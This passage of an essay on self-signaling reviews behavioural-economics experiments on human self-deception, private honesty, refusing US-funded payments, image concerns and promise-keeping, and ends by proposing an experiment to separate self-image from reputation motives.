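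Soo Hong Chew and colleagues found more extreme errors several months after an IQ test. Some participants remembered failures as successes, and some claimed to have solved puzzles they had never seen. Saucet and Villeval point out that this evidence is weakened because participants saw the correct answers before saying how they had done. They may have looked at a solution and felt sure they would have got it right.

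The results on immediate bias are mixed. Zimmermann found none, and neither did Alexander Coutts in an experiment where people knew they would learn the truth at the end. Christoph Drobner found a stronger bias when people didn't expect to learn their true rank. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a flattering belief is less useful to someone who will soon learn the truth. Thomas Buser and colleagues gave the same people three different tests and found that those who discounted bad news on one weren't especially likely to do so on another. Self-deception therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed trait that some people have and others lack.

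These experiments are better controlled than most studies of kindness, but they may exaggerate how defensive a donor would be. A donor who accepts a bad audit of their charity and moves their money gains new evidence that they care, while someone who accepts a low test score gains only a more accurate belief. But researchers can reveal a test score, whereas nobody will ever tell a donor how kind they really are. If Drobner is right, this lack of feedback should make flattering beliefs about kindness easier to keep.

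### Making bad news easier to accept

People sometimes doubt the source of bad news instead of the news itself. In an experiment by Michael Thaler, which Bénabou and Henkel describe, participants estimated a figure by choosing a number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A source that either always told the truth or always lied then told them that the true figure was higher or lower. Since they had thought both answers equally likely, neither message should have affected their trust in the source. It didn't on neutral subjects such as geography, but on political subjects participants distrusted sources whose messages were bad for their own party. A donor who reads a critical audit of a charity might likewise decide that the auditors are biased against it.

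If people resist evidence because it threatens their view of themselves, they should resist it less once the threat is gone. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this in China, in a year when the national university entrance exam fell during Ramadan. They showed Muslim students a graph of how much fasting lowered exam results and paid them to read the size of the effect correctly. Many students read it as much smaller than it was. Students who had first read arguments by Muslim clerics that they could pause the fast for the exam made this mistake half as often. They could accept what the graph showed and still think of themselves as good Muslims.

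Some people also seem to guard against their own bias. Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see a product's quality or their own commission first. About half chose quality first, which made it harder for them to talk themselves into recommending whatever paid best. Those who chose the commission first gave more self-serving advice.

A donor could do something similar by deciding, before an audit comes out, what result would make them stop giving. Auditors could follow the clerics' example and point out that the charity had looked like a reasonable choice at the time, which is true in the example because it had an 80% chance of working. That might make donors more willing to believe that the pumps are broken. It might also make some of them so comfortable with the first gift that they see no need to do anything about the next one.

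## Is the audience really oneself?

Researchers who see people behave well in private often conclude that those people are performing for themselves. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. People do good, or refuse to do wrong, when nobody can see them.
2. How readily they do so depends on what the act would show about them, even when its consequences stay the same.
3. No real or imagined observer explains this.
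4. So the audience is the self.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that people who behave this way must have some audience. Someone who thinks lying is wrong might tell the truth on a desert island without hoping to learn anything about their own honesty.

### Honesty without witnesses

The first premise is secure. In a test that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced, people roll a die in private and report the result. Higher numbers pay more, except six, which pays nothing. If everyone told the truth, each number would make up about a sixth of the reports, so a surplus of fives shows that some people lied, but not which ones. Bénabou and Henkel report the original estimates that 39% of people told the truth and only 22% lied to get the highest payment. A later analysis of 90 such experiments in 47 countries found the same reluctance to lie.

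Le Maux and colleagues' findings also give some support to the second premise. People's honesty changed when they learned how others had behaved, even though no one else could see their rolls. Self-signaling predicts this, because what a report shows about a person depends on what other people do. But people may also take others' behaviour as a guide to what is acceptable.

### Refusing to thank the US government

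Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues (2020), in *Political Identity*, gave 1,152 young Pakistani men a personality survey and then offered them a bonus for completing it. To get the bonus, a man had to tick a box thanking the funder for its generosity. The funder was either the US government or a university in Lahore, and the bonus was 100 or 500 rupees, at a time when a manual worker earned 400 to 500 rupees a day. Some forms promised privacy, while others implied that the rest of the room would see who accepted. The shares who refused were:

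| | US government | Lahore university |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rupees, private | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| 100 rupees, public | 17.0% | 11.1% |
| 500 rupees, private | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| 500 rupees, public | 14.8% | 9.7% |

In a second study, in men's homes around Lahore, 34% refused 100 rupees from the US government. The interviewers who paid them couldn't tell who had refused, because a random extra payment disguised the bonus. Some men would turn down a bonus from anyone, and this study had no neutral funder to show how many. In the first study, which had one, about 17 of the 25 percentage points were attributed to the US government. When refusing cost a full day's wage in that study, the difference between the two funders was small enough to be chance.

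The public forms help test the third premise. Men refused the 100 rupees less often when they expected to be seen; if they had been refusing in order to impress the others, they should have refused more often. The fall was 11 points when measured against the university's offers, which was only just statistically significant. Most men who refused in private thought the others would accept, so an audience may have made them hide an unpopular view. Politeness towards the researchers would also have encouraged men to accept. A wish to impress the other men or be polite to the researchers therefore does not explain the private refusals very well.

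An imagined audience is harder to exclude than a real one. A man might picture his father hearing that he had thanked America. A religious believer may think God sees every choice, even one that the experiment keeps anonymous.

The unstated premise, that people are unsure of their own values, is harder to defend. A man who is certain that he dislikes the US government has reason not to thank it, because he isn't grateful and would be lying if he said he was. He would learn nothing about himself by refusing. Bursztyn and colleagues take their idea of identity from Akerlof and Kranton, who treat it as part of what a person wants, not something the person is trying to find out. The men who refused the US bonus also reported more negative views of the US government, though not of the Japanese one, which fits plain hostility. It would be evidence for self-signaling if men who were *unsure* of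 their loyalties refused most often.

### Refusing to click on an offensive statement

Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, took the participant's own money out of the choice. They asked 548 people, mostly German students, to submit one of two statements anonymously. Supporting the protection of the environment earned another participant €2. Submitting "I support the destruction of the environment" sent €15 to a charity for children with cancer. The researchers told participants that they wouldn't use the answers for anything else, such as an opinion poll. All 548 had preferred the €15 donation when they could choose it directly, yet 44% refused to submit the offensive statement. (Bénabou and Henkel's later review gives the figure as 40%.)

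Confusion doesn't explain much of this. When the researchers swapped the payments for a separate group, so that the decent statement triggered the donation, 96% chose it. In the main experiment, 80% remembered at the end of the session what the offensive statement would have done.

It is less clear what the refusers would have learned about themselves by clicking. Nearly everyone in the sample said that protecting the environment was important, so few can have doubted that they cared about it. Clicking to get €15 for sick children is also hardly evidence that a student wants to destroy the environment, because the student has a good reason to click. Self-signaling fits better if the trait is integrity, since clicking might show that a person will say anything for enough money. But refusing might then show that they care more about their own purity than about children with cancer. To apply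 the theory, one would have to ask participants whether they thought a refusal showed integrity or this concern for their own purity.

The same people faced other choices between a principle and a better outcome, which makes it possible to check some rival explanations:

| Task | Choice that put the principle first | Share who made it | Correlation with refusing to click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Waiting at red lights on a screen because the rules said to | 37% | 0.04 |
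| Lost donation | Backing a donation that others had already cancelled | 32% | 0.15 |
| Message | Refusing to mislead another participant to trigger a donation | 39% | −0.06 |
| Bribe | Refusing to pay someone off to get a larger donation | 20% | 0.19 |

A tendency to follow rules doesn't explain why people refused to click. Refusing was almost unrelated to waiting at the lights, which cost people about €2 and helped nobody. Those who refused were also not especially unwilling to lie to another participant, so a general dislike of saying false things doesn't explain the refusals either. The lost donation tests for an *expressive* motive, a wish to take the right side even when it changes nothing. This motive was positively but only weakly related to refusing to click.

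One yes-or-no choice is a crude measure of a motive, so the true correlations may be higher than the measured ones. The low correlations are also hard to reconcile with self-signaling. If some people care much more than others about seeing themselves as principled, they should have stood out across the tasks, and they didn't. Bénabou and colleagues conclude that whether people put principle first depends on the situation.

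### Changing what a choice reveals

A more direct test of the second premise keeps the choice the same and changes what people think it shows. The message about cruelty to animals before the ballot on dehorning cattle did this. Bénabou and Henkel describe several other attempts.

In one experiment, Luca Henkel and Christian Zimpelmann had people choose between stocks and a safe asset after seeing how much ten stockholders and ten other people had given to charity. The researchers drew these twenty people at random, so stockholders looked generous to some participants and stingy to others. The stingier the stockholders looked, the fewer participants chose stocks, although the donations had no bearing on what a stock would earn.

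In another, by Schneider, participants saw which of two products ten other people had chosen. Some learned that the ten were right-wing extremists, and these participants were willing to pay less for the product the extremists preferred. Schneider had first given everyone a test that supposedly measures hidden racism, to make them less sure of themselves. The procedure was *double-blind*, meaning the researcher couldn't link anyone's choices to their identity. Schneider also told an extra group that he expected them to name lower prices. This made no difference, so participants probably weren't trying to please him.

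Self-signaling explains both results, but so does distaste. Many people wouldn't want to wear a murderer's jumper, though they don't fear it would reveal them to be murderers. If the aversion comes from self-doubt, people who hadn't just taken the racism test should mind the extremists' product less.

A study of Indonesian bank customers comes closer to testing the role of doubt. Customers wanted a "platinum" credit card more than a plainer card with the same benefits, but those who had just described something they were proud of wanted it less. This fits the idea that the card reassures people about their own worth. But people also show their cards to others, and someone who feels proud may care less about impressing them.

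### A mirror beside the screen

In *Facing Yourself*, Falk (2017) literally made people their own audience. Participants could either take money and have someone else receive a painful but harmless electric shock, or give up the money and prevent the shock. Beside the screen, some participants saw themselves on live video or in a mirror, while others saw a neutral video or nothing. Those who could see themselves were significantly less likely to take the money.

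The mirror is the more convincing of the two treatments, since a camera might make people wonder who else is watching. But the mirror result could occur even if no one was trying to learn about their own character. According to an older theory in psychology, paying attention to oneself makes people try harder to live up to standards they already hold. A participant who is quite sure that hurting people for money is wrong might find that harder to ignore while looking at their own face. Seeing any face might also make people feel watched, which researchers could test by showing some participants a stranger's face.

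### Choices that may not take effect

Like Bodner's pledges, a gift that may never take effect gives people evidence of their own good values at a low expected cost. Self-signallers should therefore give more readily when their choice might not count, while people who care only about outcomes have no reason to choose differently.

Zachary Grossman tested this in 2015 with dictator games. People were slightly more generous when their choice had a one in three chance of counting than when it was certain to count, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

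The size of the change that theory predicts depends on how much people care about their self-image. In the earlier example, half of all people are kind, and giving is worth 1 point to them and −2 to everyone else. If people read their own acts correctly, the shares who choose to give are:

| Value of being sure one is kind (L) | Choice always counts | Choice counts one time in three |
|---|---|---|
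| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

With L at 0.5, the good news isn't worth its cost even when it is cheaper, and with L at 5 everyone gives already. The last row doesn't much resemble real dictator games, in which plenty of people keep the money, so Grossman's result suggests that the motive is weak or that something works against it. The direction of the effect can vary too. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) compares a single direct question with a list of prices, only one of which will count. In their model, the direct question inflates giving more than the list does when image concerns are weak, and less when they are strong.

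Uncertainty may work against self-signaling because it also gives people an excuse to be less generous. In *Actions and the Self*, Regner and Matthey studied a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to send back. The second players stated how much they would return at several probabilities that the repayment would go through. About twice as many seemed to use the uncertainty as an excuse to return less as seemed to use it to see themselves as generous at a low expected cost. An average over both groups could easily hide the second group's behaviour.

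A clear rise in giving wouldn't have settled the question either. Chen and Schonger (2016), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, found that people were more likely to donate as the consequences became more hypothetical. They attribute this to duty, meaning that some people care first about doing the right thing and only then about its consequences. When a person will probably not have to pay, it also costs less to act on duty or to get the warm glow of deciding to give.

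When a question is purely hypothetical, the chance of paying is zero, and people usually say they would pay more than they really do. Self-signaling predicts that this *hypothetical bias* should be largest for choices that reflect well on a person. Consistent with this, Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found that people offered more to protect endangered animals when the question was hypothetical than when the money was real, but that real money made no significant difference to their offers for a restaurant voucher.

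The bias also seems to disappear when a choice costs the person no money. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel let participants redirect a donation so that it would save an expected three people from tuberculosis instead of one. This was a version of the *trolley problem*, the puzzle of whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In the hypothetical version 21% refused to redirect the money, compared with 24% when each decision had a one in ten chance of being carried out. But real stakes made a large difference when participants had to choose between a donation and money for themselves. These patterns show that people like to look good when it costs them no money, but not whether they want to look good to themselves or to whoever reads the answers.

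### A promise with an escape route

*Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025) reports an experiment meant to study both audiences. In pairs, 254 students could promise each other to choose £6 each rather than £10 for themselves and nothing for the other. Before choosing, each student had to count the ones in 15 grids of digits. If the computer cut them off before they finished, it chose between the two splits at random.

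For some students, the cut-off came so late that everyone would know a selfish split was deliberate. For the rest, it could come at any moment, so a student could break a promise and let the partner blame the computer. The share who broke their promises was 24% without this cover and 51% with it. Being able to exchange promises raised the share choosing the even split by 38 percentage points without cover and by 19 with it, so about half of the effect of promising remained when the partner could no longer tell who was to blame.

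That remaining half might reflect a wish to see oneself as someone who keeps promises. If so, some students should have welcomed a way to break a promise without choosing to. They could work slowly, hope for a cut-off, and have an even chance of ending up with £10. Nobody seems to have done this, since students who had promised were no slower than students who hadn't, or than a control group whose choices affected nobody else.

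This is evidence against self-deception, but students had very little to gain by dawdling. Suppose a student would finish in 104 seconds, the average in a trial run, and thinks a cut-off is equally likely at any point in the five minutes. Dawdling for another 30 seconds raises the chance of a cut-off by 10 percentage points. A cut-off is worth £2 on average to someone who would otherwise take £6, and only half of the students' decisions counted, so the student would gain about 10 pence. Working slowly also hurts a person's self-image by making them look bad at counting. Students who keep promises simply because they think they should would have had no reason to dawdle at all.

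Other comparisons also suggest that the social audience matters more. Grossman varied both what recipients could see and the chance that a choice would count, and found signs of social signaling but not of self-signaling. Bottan and colleagues estimated how much Americans would pay to have a higher income relative to others, and how much they would pay for others to *think* their income was higher. Respondents valued the first, a kind of self-image, at no more than 19% of the second. Bénabou and Henkel think the design probably understates self-image, and pride in one's income may not be a good guide to pride in one's kindness. Still, these results and the bracelet's failure to make students more generous make it hard to argue that self-image is usually the stronger motive.

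### Reputation as a habit

Wolff (2025), in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, goes further and doubts that people signal to themselves at all. On this view, the desire for a good self-image is really a desire for a good reputation. People seem to self-signal in the laboratory because their psychology is suited to the social incentives of everyday life, and they still act on it in artificial situations where those incentives are missing.

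Such a habit would be useful. If there is a one in ten chance that other people will hear about a stingy act, and the damage to a person's reputation would cost them $100, the act has an expected cost of $10, so it is worth giving up $5 to avoid it. Someone who worked out the odds each time would sometimes get them wrong, and might do better to behave decently by habit. In a laboratory the chance of discovery may be zero, but a habit that has been useful for twenty years won't disappear during a half-hour experiment.

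Wolff's account can also accommodate the second premise. A habit of protecting one's reputation has to include some sense of how acts look to others, so new information about stockholders or extremists would affect the habit in private too. Beliefs about oneself also respond to social incentives. In experiments by Schwardmann and van der Weele and by Soldà and colleagues, people who knew they would have to persuade someone of their ability became more confident in it, and were more persuasive as a result.

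One reply is that the account may explain where self-signaling came from without showing that it doesn't exist. People eat because they are hungry, even if hunger evolved because it keeps them alive. Similarly, evolution or upbringing might have protected people's reputations by making them want to think well of themselves. People with that desire would still be self-signaling, because they would act partly to learn something good about themselves. Wolff's view competes with self-signaling as an explanation only if people in private respond to how an act would look to others and not to what they learn about themselves from it.

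The Pakistani men are the best evidence against that stronger claim. If they refused in private out of a habit of managing their reputation, they should have refused more often when others could see them, but they seem to have refused less often. Wolff could answer that the habit formed among family and friends, whose opinions differ from those of a room full of strangers. That is possible, but it is very hard to test for a habit that could have formed around any audience a person has ever had.

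The two views differ on the effect of experience. A habit should fade at least a little as people make many truly private choices and find that nothing happens to them as a result. A wish to think well of oneself needn't fade for that reason, though people may learn less about themselves from each successive choice.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A better test would first have to account for confused participants. Bénabou and Henkel cite a finding that 22% of people misunderstand something important about the dictator game, and confused people choose more or less at random. The usual remedy is to add a placebo condition that is as complicated as the original but doesn't involve self-image. Exley and Kessler used one to show that image explains only a minority of information avoidance.

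Participants may also behave as they think the researcher wants. A double-blind procedure helps, but only if participants believe in it, and it can't remove an audience they only imagine. An *obfuscated follow-up*, in which researchers contact people again later with a survey that seems unrelated, also helps. Henkel and Zimpelmann used one and found that the information about donations had lasting effects on attitudes to stocks.

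Researchers could get around the problem of an imagined audience by changing something that only the participant knows. They could show new participants how a few earlier ones had behaved, then let them donate privately. As in the stockholder experiment, they would draw the earlier participants at random, so that giving looked like a strong sign of kindness to some new participants and a weak one to others. Before choosing, half of the new participants would also see a reliable report on their own past generosity, which no onlooker, real or imagined, would have.

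For example, the strong version could use the figures from the empty street, where half of kind people and a tenth of the others give. In the weak version, half of kind people and 40% of the others give. The table shows how many percentage points surer of their kindness people would be after giving than after refusing:

| | Giving is a strong sign | Giving is a weak sign |
|---|---|---|
| No report (60% sure of being kind) | 43 | 10 |
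| Reassuring report (95% sure) | 8 | 2 |

A self-signaller without a report has much more reason to give in the strong version, while one with a reassuring report has only slightly more. On Wolff's account, the strong version should increase giving about equally with or without the report, because the report doesn't change how the gift would look to anyone else. If people give out of duty, for the warm glow or to help the charity, they should give the same amount in both versions.

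The study would have to be large, because it compares one difference with another, and it would need a placebo condition in which the money on both sides belonged to strangers. It would also have to follow people who got a disappointing report, since they might give more to prove it wrong or less because they believed it. A defender of Wolff's account could still object that, in daily life, people who know they are generous usually have a reputation for it, so a good report might make them feel their reputation was safe. Researchers could partly answer this by showing a similar report to a stranger but not to the participant, who would be told only that the stranger had seen it.
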